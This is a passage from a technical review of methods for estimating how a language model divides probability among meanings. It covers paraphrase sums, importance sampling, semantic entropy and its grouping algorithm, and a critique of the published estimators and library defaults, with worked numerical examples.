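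Each paraphrase needs its own score because multiplying the target's likelihood by the number of sentences would give $10^{-6}$, ten times too much. *Apples to Apples?* (2026), a paper on comparing language models across languages, criticises the assumption that paraphrases should have similar probabilities because they mean the same thing, and argues that we have no theoretical reason to expect two paraphrases to be closer in probability than a sentence and its translation.

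The average can also hide how uneven the likelihoods are. If one paraphrase has a likelihood of $9\times10^{-8}$ and the other 999 have $10^{-11}$ each, the average is almost exactly $10^{-10}$, but a list without that one paraphrase would give a total of only about $10^{-8}$. Finding the most likely wordings therefore matters more than finding many. The total can stop growing as the list gets longer even if the list is far from complete, because the paraphraser may fail to produce the missing wordings.

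Paraphrases of a short sentence also miss longer answers that contain the same message. If step 3 leaves out the end marker, the estimate also counts longer answers that begin with a paraphrase. This requires that no string on the list be the beginning of another, and that the judge accept every possible continuation, including one that retracts the statement.

### Adding up near copies of a memorized text

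Researchers who study memorization have computed this kind of sum for near copies of training text. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that a model, given 50 tokens from a text in its training data, will reproduce the next 50 with at most five token insertions, deletions or substitutions.

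For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, Meta's Llama 1 13B reproduced the original text exactly with probability 0.1431. Two near copies had probabilities of 0.1477 and 0.0671, which raised the total to 0.3579. A search that kept the 20 most likely partial continuations at each step found more near copies and brought the total to 0.716, five times the probability of the exact text. Summing over every near copy would be impossible, because more than $10^{12}$ strings differ from the original by at most two substitutions.

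For another passage, with a total probability near 0.01, the search found 89% of the probability that Cooper and colleagues estimated from 10,000 sampled outputs. The search took about as much computation as sampling 20 outputs. Cooper and colleagues estimate that plain sampling needs about 100,000 outputs to reliably estimate a probability of 0.001. By the formula for the relative error, that many outputs give an error of 10%.

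Cooper and colleagues used top-k sampling with $k=40$, which can give the exact text probability zero even when near copies are common. They called a passage extractable if its probability was at least 0.001. With Llama 2 70B, 1,606 passages of the novel passed this threshold only when near copies were included, and for 1,289 of them the exact text had probability zero. The highest total probability among the 1,606 was 0.863. Many of the differences between the near copies and the exact text were trivial, such as a space after a dash.

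Multiplying the exact-match figures by a fixed factor would not have corrected them, because the exact text's share of the total probability varied too much. Among extractable passages, the median share was 27.5% for Llama 2 7B on *The Great Gatsby* and 0.03% for Olmo 2 7B on Wikipedia. Getting the total from the exact text's probability would mean multiplying by about four in the first case and by more than 3,000 in the second.

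These sums work partly because memorization concentrates probability around one string. A message that the model has not memorized may be spread over far more wordings, so a few hundred strings may cover very little of its probability. Edit counts also don't measure similarity of meaning. Inserting "not" is a single edit that can reverse a sentence, and a faithful paraphrase may share few tokens with the original.

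### A paraphrase generator as a proposal

Summing the probabilities of a list of paraphrases omits those that the generator could have produced but did not. If the generator's probability $g(s)$ for each string is known, importance sampling can include them by averaging the weights $p(s\mid x)/g(s)$ over all generated strings, counting duplicates. On average, this estimate equals the total probability of all paraphrases that the generator can produce. Unlike the sum, it is not a guaranteed lower bound, because any one estimate can be too high.

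Suppose a generator produces 10,000 different paraphrases with equal probability, and the model gives each a likelihood of $10^{-11}$. A thousand draws will contain about 950 distinct paraphrases, whose likelihoods add up to about $10^{-8}$. Using the generator as a proposal distribution gives a better estimate, because every draw has weight $10^{-11}/10^{-4}=10^{-7}$, which is exactly the total likelihood of all 10,000 paraphrases.

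Now suppose the true probability of the message is $10^{-6}$, because the model usually adds a polite opening that the generator never writes. The estimate is still $10^{-7}$, a tenth of the true value. All the weights are equal, so the sample variance is zero and the estimate looks exact. The variance measures only how much the weights differ among strings the generator produces, so it doesn't reflect the missing probability.

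Angell and colleagues mix the target model's token probabilities into the proposal so that every string can appear, but a small sample will usually still miss the polite versions. In the example, suppose each draw comes from the generator or the target model with equal probability. A polite version drawn from the target model has weight 2, because the mixed proposal produces it half as often as the model does. If each sample has 1,000 draws, only about one sample in 2,200 will contain a polite version, and the estimate from that sample will be about 0.002, which is 2,000 times too high. The other samples will still give about $10^{-7}$.

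The method also requires $g(s)$ for the exact token string, which a service that returns only text does not provide. If the generator and the target model tokenize text differently, the same sentence is a different token string for each, and the simple ratio no longer applies.

*Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models* (Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2024) uses importance sampling with the opposite aim of finding answers that differ in meaning, in order to estimate how a model divides its probability among meaning classes. The method starts from one answer and ranks token replacements by how much the original token matters to the meaning, how much the new token would change it, and how likely the model is to write the new token. In "Albert Einstein proposed the theory of relativity", replacing "Einstein" changes the meaning much more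 than replacing "proposed" with "introduced". The method makes a highly ranked replacement, discards the text after it, and has the model complete the answer.

The proposal probability of an answer $s$ is difficult to compute exactly, because many different first answers could lead to it. Aichberger and colleagues make assumptions about which position $t$ the method will change, and obtain

$$q(s\mid x)=\frac{p(s\mid x)}{p(s_t\mid x,s_1,\dots,s_{t-1})}$$

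The weight $p/q$ is then the model's probability for the token the method inserted. If the model would have sampled that token 5% of the time, the answer has weight 0.05.

They tested the method on three question-answering datasets with four models of 2.7 to 30 billion parameters, using ten answers per question. On one dataset, it found 74% more meaning classes than plain sampling. They also measured how often a wrong answer had a higher uncertainty score than a right one. On TruthfulQA, where answers are whole sentences, the new method raised this figure by 6 to 10 percentage points, for example from 84.6% to 92.0% for the smallest model. On the other two datasets, where answers are shorter, no model gained as much as one point. These results show that the diverse answers help detect errors on some tasks, but not that the estimated class probabilities are accurate.

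### A closed list of phrases

Another option is to fix the list of phrases in advance and force or ask the model to choose from it. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, assigns each phrase to one of a few states, such as "urgent" or "routine", and everything else to a category called "unexpressed". In an illustrative medical example, the phrases have these probabilities:

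| Phrase | State | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| urgent review | urgent | 0.45 |
| immediate escalation | urgent | 0.15 |
| routine follow-up | routine | 0.25 |
| insufficient information | unsure | 0.10 |
| other responses | unexpressed | 0.05 |

Adding the probabilities of the phrases for each state gives 0.60, 0.25 and 0.10. Dixon then divides these by their total, 0.95, to get 0.63, 0.26 and 0.11. The last step, calibration, adjusts these figures to match the correct probabilities in cases where those are known. In the example, calibration changes the figures to 0.51, 0.48 and 0.01.

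The 0.60 is the probability that the model will write one of the two urgent phrases, while the calibrated figure of 0.51 estimates the probability that the patient's case is urgent, given the evidence in the prompt. A developer who wants to know how often the model will recommend urgent review needs the 0.60, even if the model's recommendations are poorly calibrated.

Dividing by the total also assumes that the list covers the same share of each state's wordings. Let $P_k$ be the true probability that the model expresses state $k$, and let $c_k$ be the share of it that falls on listed phrases. The normalized figure is

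$$\frac{c_kP_k}{\sum_j c_jP_j}$$

The shares cancel only if they are equal. Suppose the model expresses "urgent" and "routine" with probability 0.5 each, but the list covers 80% of the first and 20% of the second. The listed totals are 0.40 and 0.10, and normalizing turns them into 0.80 and 0.20.

Calibration can sometimes correct this. Dixon's version computes the log ratio of each state's probability to that of a reference state, then fits a linear function from these log ratios to the correct ones. Unequal coverage adds $\log(c_k/c_j)$ to the log ratio of states $k$ and $j$. If each state's coverage is the same in every case, this term is constant and the linear function can remove it. If coverage varies with the evidence or the phrasing of the prompt, the error remains.

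Dixon also proves a limit on the error that the list and its scores can cause before calibration. Let $e$ be the total probability of strings that the list omits or assigns to the wrong state, plus any error in the computed likelihoods. If the true total for all the states is at least $m_0$, and $e$ is smaller than $m_0$, the absolute errors in the normalized probabilities add up to at most

$$\frac{2e}{m_0}$$

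With $e=0.03$, the limit is 0.075 when $m_0=0.8$ and 0.30 when $m_0=0.2$, so the same omission matters more when the model rarely expresses any of the states. But in free text, $e$ depends on the probability of wordings that nobody has listed.

In one experiment, Dixon classified 200 short market commentaries by hand as favourable to risk, unfavourable, mixed or unclear. Probabilities computed from phrases identified the right class 88.5% of the time, compared with 81.5% when the same model stated its probabilities as numbers. In another experiment, Dixon constructed cases whose correct probabilities were known exactly, and used two small OpenAI models to fit the calibration on 240 cases and test it on 100 others. Regions designed to contain the correct probabilities 90% of the time did so in 94% and 90% of the test cases. The correlation between the spread of the model's probabilities over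 phrases and the spread of the correct probabilities rose from −0.001 before calibration to 0.74 after it.

The second experiment avoided missing wordings by restricting the model to three response codes, whose combined probability was always above 0.9999998. The sum is practically complete, as with a lettered list of options, but it measures how often the model chooses a code. Dixon does not extend the result to unrestricted prose, where the service returns probabilities for only the most likely tokens at each position, so the probability of a phrase containing any other token is unknown.

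## Semantic entropy: grouping sampled answers by mutual entailment

Sampling from the model avoids the gaps in a list of paraphrases, but someone still has to work out which of the sampled answers mean the same thing. Kuhn and colleagues automated that step in 2023. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, extended the method to newer models and longer texts. It has three steps:

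1. Sample several answers to the same question, usually ten.
2. Put answers that mean the same thing into one group.
3. Estimate the probability of each group and compute the entropy of these probabilities.

The result is the semantic entropy, a single number that measures how much the model's answers vary in meaning. Both teams wanted it mainly as a warning sign, since a model that gives a different answer each time is probably guessing. But to compute it, they first had to estimate the probability of each meaning.

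### Entropy over strings and over meanings

The entropy of a distribution with probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$ is

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$$

It is zero when one outcome is certain and reaches its maximum, $\ln k$, when $k$ outcomes are equally likely. Kuhn and colleagues' model that answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1 has an entropy over strings of

$$-(0.5\ln0.5+0.4\ln0.4+0.1\ln0.1)=0.94$$

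Merging the first two answers leaves two meanings, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1:

$$-(0.9\ln0.9+0.1\ln0.1)=0.33$$

If the second answer had been "Rome", no answers would merge and the entropy would stay at 0.94. The entropy over strings is therefore the same whether the model splits its probability between two cities or two ways of naming one city.

The difference of 0.62 is uncertainty about wording. Writing $S$ for the string and $C$ for its meaning class, the total always splits into two parts:

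$$H(S)=H(C)+\sum_c P(c)\,H(S\mid C=c)$$

When the model names Paris, its two wordings have probabilities 5/9 and 4/9, with an entropy of 0.69. Multiplying this by 0.9 gives the 0.62. The second part is never negative, so semantic entropy cannot exceed the entropy over strings. The gap should be widest for long answers, because people can word them in many ways.

Semantic entropy does not depend on which meaning is most likely. A model that answered "London" with probability 0.9 and "Paris" with probability 0.1 would also have a semantic entropy of 0.33.

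### The grouping algorithm

One text entails another if anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second. To test whether two answers entail each other, Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa-large, a small language model that other researchers had trained to label pairs of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Put the first answer in a group of its own.
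2. Take the next answer, and compare it with the first member of an existing group.
3. Write the question in front of both answers, so that the classifier reads each as a reply to it.
4. Run the classifier twice, to test whether the old answer entails the new one and whether the new one entails the old.
5. If both results are "entailment", add the new answer to the group. Otherwise, try the next group.
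6. If no group matches, start a new group with this answer.
7. Go back to step 2 until every answer has a group.

Comparing each new answer with one member of each group is enough if sameness of meaning is transitive. The classifier's predictions are not perfectly transitive, so the groups can depend on the order in which the answers are processed.

In the worst case, every answer has a different meaning, and the algorithm compares all $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of the $n$ answers. Ten answers make 45 pairs, and each pair takes two runs of the classifier. If all ten answers have the same meaning, the algorithm compares only nine pairs, and if they have three meanings, it compares at most 24. The classifier uses much less compute than the model that generates the answers. Most of the compute goes to sampling, which makes the method use five to ten times as much compute as generating a single answer,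 according to *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024).

Kuhn and colleagues checked the classifier against 300 samples they labelled by hand from each of two question sets. It agreed with their labels 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 95.5% of the time (95.3% in their appendix) on CoQA, where each question is about a passage given to the model. At a temperature of 1.5, many answers were nonsensical strings of words from the passage, and agreement fell to 61% on 100 examples.

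At an error rate of 7.3%, a question with nine comparisons would have about an even chance of at least one mistake if errors were independent. Each mistake can move a tenth of the sample into the wrong group. Farquhar and colleagues mostly replaced DeBERTa with GPT-3.5. They gave it the question and two possible answers and asked whether the first entailed the second.

### Predicting which answers are wrong

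Both teams tested how well semantic entropy separates wrong answers from right ones. Their main measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right answer, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

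Suppose two wrong answers have entropies of 1.2 and 0.3, and three right answers have entropies of 0, 0.3 and 0.8. There are six pairs of a wrong and a right answer. The 1.2 is higher than all three of the right answers' entropies, and the 0.3 is higher than one and ties with another. Counting the tie as half, the AUROC is 4.5 out of 6, or 0.75.

Kuhn and colleagues tested OPT, a family of models from Meta, on about 8,000 questions from each set. They sampled ten answers per question to compute the entropy and generated a separate answer to grade as right or wrong. They counted this answer as right if it shared a long enough sequence of words with the reference answer. The table gives their results for the largest model, which had 30 billion parameters.

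| | TriviaQA | CoQA |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 50.6% | 82.4% |
| Average number of meanings, right answers | 1.89 | 1.27 |
| Average number of meanings, wrong answers | 3.89 | 1.77 |
| AUROC, number of meanings | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| AUROC, entropy over strings, adjusted for length | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| AUROC, semantic entropy | 0.83 | 0.77 |

On TriviaQA, the model's sampled answers had about twice as many distinct meanings when it got the question wrong as when it got it right. But grouping answers by meaning added only 0.01 to 0.03 to the AUROC of length-adjusted entropy over strings, which already had most of the predictive power. Semantic entropy worked best at a temperature of 0.5, because lower temperatures gave too little variety and higher ones produced more bad answers. On CoQA, length-adjusted entropy over strings did better than semantic entropy at high temperatures,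 where the grouping failed.

Farquhar and colleagues found a larger advantage. They tested six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on five sets of questions, which gave 30 pairs of model and task. The tasks covered trivia, general knowledge, biology, real Google searches and arithmetic. The models had to answer in full sentences and without any supporting passage, since with the passages they made too few errors to study. GPT-4 graded the answers against the references. The average AUROCs were:

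| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.698 |
| Entropy over strings, adjusted for length | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal state | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy's advantage over string entropy was 0.10, several times what Kuhn and colleagues had found. Longer answers are a likely reason, because there are more ways to say the same thing in a full sentence, although the models and the grading had also changed. Semantic entropy's average stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 for every model family and size.

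The method can detect only errors that vary from one sample to the next, which Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations. In their example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D. A model that has learned a common misconception will repeat it in every sample, and the semantic entropy of its answers will be zero.

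### Splitting a passage into claims

Whole passages rarely mean exactly the same thing. Two biographies of the same person, for example, may agree on the birthplace and disagree on the profession. Resampling one sentence at a time doesn't solve this, because the new sentence may be about the person's family and the old one about their work. The two sentences then count as different meanings even if the model assigns high probability to both facts.

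Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage, and then checked the biographies claim by claim:

1. A model splits the biography into separate factual claims.
2. For each claim, a model writes six questions that the claim could answer, without giving the answer away. For "She was born in Leeds", one might be "Where was she born?"
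3. GPT-4 answers each question three times, as briefly as possible, with the preceding text of the biography in the prompt.
4. The algorithm groups the three answers together with the original claim and computes their semantic entropy.
5. The average over the six questions is the claim's uncertainty score.

If the original claim is "Leeds" and the three answers are "Leeds", "Leeds" and "York", the groups have sizes three and one, and the entropy is 0.56. Four items can form groups in only five combinations of sizes, so a single question gives a coarse score. Averaging over six questions gives a finer score and reduces the effect of badly aimed questions, which were the main source of errors. GPT-4 often declined to answer, and if more than half of the answers contained a phrase such as "not available", the researchers set the entropy to its maximum.

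They also loosened the grouping rule because DeBERTa, which they used here, missed some true matches. Two answers now counted as equivalent if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other.

The biographies contained 150 claims, of which the researchers judged 45 false. Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than either of two ways of asking GPT-4 whether a claim was true. But if users rejected more than 20% of the claims, starting with the most suspicious, one of those alternatives left a slightly more accurate set. The dataset is small, and claims about the same person are not independent. The procedure also requires 18 extra answers per claim, or 2,700 for the 150 claims.

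Splitting a passage also changes which probability the method estimates. In the example, the share for "Leeds" estimates how likely GPT-4 is to name Leeds when asked where the woman was born, not how often its biographies of her would state that she was born there, since many might leave out her birthplace.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Later evaluations differ on how well semantic entropy compares with other methods. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested six methods on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with three sets of questions. When the prompt contained no solved examples and GPT-4o mini graded the answers, semantic entropy had the highest average AUROC for both models, 0.760 and 0.712, compared with 0.725 and 0.656 for the runners-up.

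The study also found that grading answers by word overlap, as Kuhn and colleagues had done, can inflate results. For Mistral on Google search questions, grading with GPT-4o mini instead lowered the AUROC of perplexity, a score based on an answer's average log-likelihood per token, from 0.852 to 0.584. The AUROC of semantic entropy fell less, from 0.836 to 0.729.

But much simpler scores came close. With five solved examples in the prompt, semantic entropy averaged 0.773 for Llama, while the standard deviation of the answers' lengths, which ignores their content, averaged 0.751. For Mistral, semantic entropy averaged 0.732 and the average length of the answers 0.713. Wrong answers tended to be longer and to vary more in length.

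Semantic entropy did much worse in *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a broader comparison covering 16 methods and 17 datasets, including mathematics, code and summaries. The table shows the average AUROC on question answering. The last two columns are for probes, simple classifiers that predict a label from the model's internal activations. Kossen and colleagues proposed training a probe to predict whether semantic entropy is high or low, so that users need only one answer per question instead of ten.

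| Model | Semantic entropy | Perplexity | Probe trained on right and wrong answers | Probe trained on semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.625 | 0.760 | 0.810 | 0.810 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.660 | 0.712 | 0.760 | 0.658 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.590 | 0.666 | 0.809 | 0.648 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.587 | 0.672 | 0.740 | 0.729 |

Perplexity beat semantic entropy on all four models, although it requires only one answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, the two studies rank these methods in opposite orders. Li and colleagues sampled five answers, while *The Illusion of Progress* sampled ten. Two of Li and colleagues' eight question-answering datasets were multiple choice, which leaves few differently worded answers to group. They also excluded refusals, which *The Illusion of Progress* counted as errors. Any of these differences could have contributed to the disagreement.

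For three of the models, the probe trained on semantic entropy predicted errors better than semantic entropy itself. One reason may be that entropy estimated from five answers is noisy, and training the probe on many questions averages out some of the noise. The probe may also detect other signs of error.

*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) compared methods in pairs across five models and four datasets, with ten answers per question. Any of three methods could plausibly be the best, and all three ranked above semantic entropy. One measures degrees of similarity between answers instead of sorting them into groups. The other two estimate how many different meanings the model could express, regardless of how likely each one is.

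*From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) reports the weakest results. When GPT-5.4 was tested on seven sets of questions, the AUROC of semantic entropy ranged from 0.48 to 0.62. Depending on the dataset, 39% to 99% of the questions a model got wrong had all their sampled answers in a single group, which makes the entropy zero. This could mean that recent models make mostly consistent errors, which semantic entropy was not designed to detect.

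The grouping may be at fault instead. Pawar and colleagues turned each answer into a vector of numbers and merged answers whose vectors were similar enough, rather than testing entailment. This can easily merge two financial summaries that differ in one figure. A related score that used the same vectors without grouping had an AUROC of 0.750 on the financial summaries, compared with 0.492 for semantic entropy. On amounts read from handwritten cheques, it had 0.774 compared with 0.500. So on these two tasks the answers did vary in a way that predicted errors, and the grouping erased that variation. The datasets were small, with 30 to 200 questions each.

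### Ranking answers without checking probabilities

These AUROCs don't measure whether the probability of any group is right. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving or squaring every entropy would leave it unchanged. Kuhn and colleagues considered the Brier score, the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). They rejected it because it would require the total probability of the correct answer, the sum they call intractable.

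With only ten samples, the share of answers in a group is a poor estimate of that total. If a meaning has probability 0.5, about one in nine sets of ten samples will put it at 0.2 or less, or at 0.8 or more. Such errors matter less when ranking thousands of questions than when estimating the probability of one particular answer. The estimate also depends on whether groups are weighted by the likelihoods of their answers or by the number of answers, and it gives no probability to meanings missing from the sample.

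A direct test would compare each group's share of ten answers with its share of a much larger sample from the same model. McCabe and colleagues ran a similar test for the entropy, using 100 answers as the reference, and found that ten answers usually give too low a value. They did not check the probabilities of individual groups.

Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues tested the calibration of semantic entropy in their review *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025, revised 2026). A confidence score is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers with a confidence of 0.7 are right. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after sorting answers into bins by confidence. They compared semantic entropy with the likelihood of the answer for the two smaller models, and with the confidence written in the model's output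 for GPT-5.2.

| Model and questions | AUROC, comparison | AUROC, semantic entropy | Calibration error, comparison | Calibration error, semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, trivia | 0.505 | 0.542 | 0.045 | 0.213 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Google searches | 0.514 | 0.577 | 0.197 | 0.028 |
| Mistral 7B, trivia | 0.621 | 0.559 | 0.044 | 0.025 |
| Mistral 7B, Google searches | 0.633 | 0.510 | 0.328 | 0.023 |
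| GPT-5.2, trivia | 0.595 | 0.624 | 0.201 | 0.328 |
| GPT-5.2, Google searches | 0.648 | 0.603 | 0.342 | 0.263 |

Abbasli and colleagues conclude that semantic entropy ranks answers well but estimates absolute probabilities only coarsely. Their AUROCs, between 0.51 and 0.62, hardly support the claim that it ranks answers well. For Mistral on Google searches, the calibration error was only 0.023, but the score barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Low calibration error doesn't imply good ranking. For example, if a model is right 30% of the time, giving every answer a confidence of 0.3 produces perfect calibration and an AUROC of 0.5.

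Even the calibration errors do not test the group probabilities, because the confidence score is a different quantity. With $M$ groups in the sample, Abbasli and colleagues define it as

$$1-\frac{H}{\ln M}$$

For the model that names Paris with probability 0.9 and London with 0.1, this gives $1-0.33/0.69$, or about 0.53. Even if the estimated probability of "Paris" is exactly right, the confidence score is far from 0.9.

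## Weighing a group of answers by likelihood or by count

Once the sampled answers are grouped by meaning, the simplest estimate of a meaning's probability is its group's share of the answers. Many researchers instead add up the likelihoods of the answers in each group and divide by the total for all groups. The model already computes these likelihoods when it samples the answers, but using them this way can make the estimate far worse.

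Suppose a model expresses meaning A with a single string of probability 0.5 and meaning B with fifty strings of probability 0.01 each. Both meanings have probability 0.5. A typical sample of ten answers contains A's string five times and five of B's strings, usually all different.

### Three estimates from one sample

Counting gives A a probability of 5/10, or 0.5. This method is right on average, though an estimate from ten answers has a standard deviation of 0.16.

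Adding up the likelihoods of all ten answers gives A a total of 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 and B a total of 5 × 0.01 = 0.05. After normalizing, A has a probability of 2.5/2.55, or 0.98. A larger sample doesn't help. In a large sample, a string with likelihood $p(s\mid x)$ makes up a share $p(s\mid x)$ of the answers, and each copy adds another $p(s\mid x)$ to its group's total. The estimate for a meaning class $c$ therefore tends to

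$$\frac{\sum_{s\in c}p(s\mid x)^2}{\sum_{s}p(s\mid x)^2}$$

For A this is 0.25/(0.25 + 50 × 0.0001), which is again 0.98. Sampling already weights strings by their probability, and the estimator does so again, so the result is the probability that A would have under whole-string sharpening with $\alpha=2$.

If a meaning has probability $P$, spread evenly over $k$ strings, its numerator is $P^2/k$. A meaning with fifty equally likely wordings therefore gets a fiftieth of the weight of an equally probable meaning with one wording. In importance sampling, the correct weight is $p/q$, which equals 1 for every answer when the model is the proposal. Weighting by $p$ would be right only if the proposal produced all strings equally often. Park and Cho, in *Efficient semantic uncertainty quantification in language models via diversity-steered sampling*, call the likelihood sum a biased estimator.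 They count answers drawn from the model and use normalized $p/q$ weights for answers drawn from another distribution.

Counting each distinct string only once removes the double weighting, but slowly. A string appears at least once in $n$ answers with probability $1-(1-p)^n$, so it adds on average

$$p\left[1-(1-p)^n\right]$$

to its group's total. With ten answers, A's string adds almost exactly 0.5, while B's fifty strings together add 0.048. Normalizing these gives A a probability of 0.91. The table repeats the calculation for larger samples.

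| Answers | Count | Likelihoods of all answers | Likelihoods of distinct strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| 500 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.50 |

The distinct-string estimate is accurate only once the sample contains most of B's probability. If B had 59,049 equally likely wordings instead of fifty, the estimate from 500 answers would still put A's probability above 0.99. Both ways of using likelihoods underestimate the probability of meanings with many wordings, and the error is worst for long answers.

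### Averaging over tokens

Long answers have low likelihoods even when the model is fairly sure of each token. If every token has probability 0.8, an answer of five tokens has a likelihood of 0.33 and one of twenty tokens 0.01. Length normalization replaces the likelihood of a string of $T$ tokens with the geometric mean of its token probabilities:

$$\bar p(s\mid x)=p(s\mid x)^{1/T}$$

Both answers then score 0.8. Kuhn and colleagues used this in some experiments and interpreted it as assuming that an answer's expected uncertainty doesn't depend on its length. Farquhar and colleagues made it part of their standard method, though they acknowledged that it has little theoretical justification.

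Suppose all the strings for A and B have five tokens. A's string now scores 0.87 and each of B's scores 0.40, so the difference shrinks from fifty-fold to about two-fold. In the typical sample of ten, the scores add up to 4.35 for A and 1.99 for B, which gives A 0.69 after normalizing. This is closer to the truth than 0.98, but it also stays the same however large the sample is.

If we count each distinct string only once, A's total is 0.87 and B's is still 1.99, so A's share is 0.30. Once all fifty of B's strings have appeared, B's total is about 20 and A's share falls to 0.04. Length normalization has changed a bias against meanings with many wordings into a bias in their favour.

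B's total exceeds one because its length-normalized scores are geometric means of token probabilities, not probabilities of whole strings. The true likelihoods of distinct complete strings never sum to more than one, but three answers with a length-normalized score of 0.4 each add up to 1.2. Repeated answers can push a total above one even without length normalization, as with A's 2.5. Dividing by the grand total makes the numbers sum to one, but doesn't make them estimates of the groups' probabilities.

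### The published formulas

Kuhn and colleagues define the probability of a meaning correctly, as the sum over all its strings. To estimate the entropy from a sample with $M$ groups $C_1,\dots,C_M$, they use

$$\hat H=-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\ln p(C_i\mid x)$$

and call this estimator unbiased. It is easy to check on the model that names Paris with probability 0.9 and London with probability 0.1. Even with both probabilities known exactly, the formula gives (0.105 + 2.303)/2, or 1.20. The true entropy is 0.33, and the maximum for two meanings is 0.69.

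The formula gives London as much weight as Paris, although the model names Paris nine times as often. Averaging over answers instead of groups would fix this. Nine "Paris" answers and one "London" answer would then give 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303, or 0.33. Collecting more answers makes the published formula's estimate less accurate. About 35% of samples of ten answers contain no "London" and give 0.105, and the rest give 1.20, so the average estimate is 0.82. With more answers, the average rises towards 1.20.

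Kossen and colleagues describe the method as treating the groups as Monte Carlo samples from the distribution over meanings. But a list of distinct groups is not such a sample, because each group appears once, however probable it is. Aichberger and colleagues call the estimator improper for a different reason, that one can sample only strings and not groups. This objection is less convincing because drawing a string and noting its group is a valid way to sample a group.

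Their replacement estimates each group's probability by counting and uses these estimates in the ordinary entropy formula. With ten answers per question, it improved the AUROC for all four models on all three datasets. The gains were 0.01 to 0.03 on CoQA and TriviaQA. On TruthfulQA, the old estimator scored 0.41 to 0.51, about as good as guessing or worse, and the new one scored 0.78 to 0.90. Since the replacement changed both the group probabilities and the averaging, these results don't show how much of the gain came from counting.

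Farquhar and colleagues' 2024 formula also corrects the averaging. It normalizes the group totals and then computes

$$\hat H=-\sum_{i=1}^{M}\hat P(C_i)\ln\hat P(C_i),\qquad \hat P(C_i)=\frac{p(C_i\mid x)}{\sum_{j}p(C_j\mid x)}$$

This gives the correct 0.33 for Paris and London if the group totals are exact. Farquhar and colleagues call it a Rao–Blackwellized estimator. Rao–Blackwellization replaces a random quantity with its expected value given some of the data, which lowers the variance without changing the mean. Here that would mean weighting each group by its probability instead of by how often it appeared. But that guarantee holds only for the true group probabilities, and the formula uses estimates. In the example of A and B, the likelihoods of the distinct strings in a typical sample of ten give an entropy of 0.30, less than half the true value of 0.69.

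They also offer a "discrete" version for models whose likelihoods aren't available, which uses each group's share of the answers. They state that it converges to the likelihood version as the sample grows, which is true if the likelihood version uses each distinct string once and doesn't normalize for length. A's share of the answers tends to 0.5, but with length normalization the likelihood version tends to 0.69 or 0.04, depending on how it treats repeated strings.

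In their experiments, the two versions detected errors about equally well. This may be because length normalization gives different answers similar weights, and weighting answers equally is the same as counting them.

### What the software computes

Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, report two bugs in the code released with the 2024 paper. First, the code did not store the probability of the special tokens that end an answer. The likelihood of "Paris" therefore included the likelihood of longer answers that begin with it, such as "Paris, France", and the likelihoods of the sampled strings occasionally summed to more than one. Second, the code occasionally put identical answers in different groups because the entailment classifier made errors.

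Other researchers often use ready-made libraries. LM-Polygraph's *lm_polygraph.estimators.semantic_entropy module* documents a choice of estimators, and *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.semantic_entropy* shows what each one computes. Users can estimate a group's probability by "sum", which adds likelihoods, optionally after removing duplicates, or by "frequency", which counts answers. They can then compute the entropy by "mean" or "direct". The defaults are "sum" and "mean", with duplicates included, and the code never normalizes the likelihood totals.

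The table applies these options to a sample with five copies of A's string and five different strings for B. The true entropy is 0.69.

| Group probability | Entropy option | A | B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, duplicates included | Mean (default) | 2.50 | 0.05 | 1.04 |
| Sum, duplicates removed | Mean | 0.50 | 0.05 | 1.84 |
| Frequency | Mean | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Sum, duplicates included | Direct | 2.50 | 0.05 | −10.70 |
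| Sum, duplicates removed | Direct | 0.50 | 0.05 | 2.48 |
| Frequency | Direct | 0.50 | 0.50 | 3.47 |

Only "frequency" with "mean" gives the right value. The documentation attributes "mean" to Kuhn and colleagues, whose formula mistakenly averages over groups. The code avoids this mistake by averaging over answers. The documentation attributes "direct" to Aichberger and colleagues, whose formula has one term per group. The code adds that term once for every answer in the group, so counting gives 3.47 instead of 0.69.

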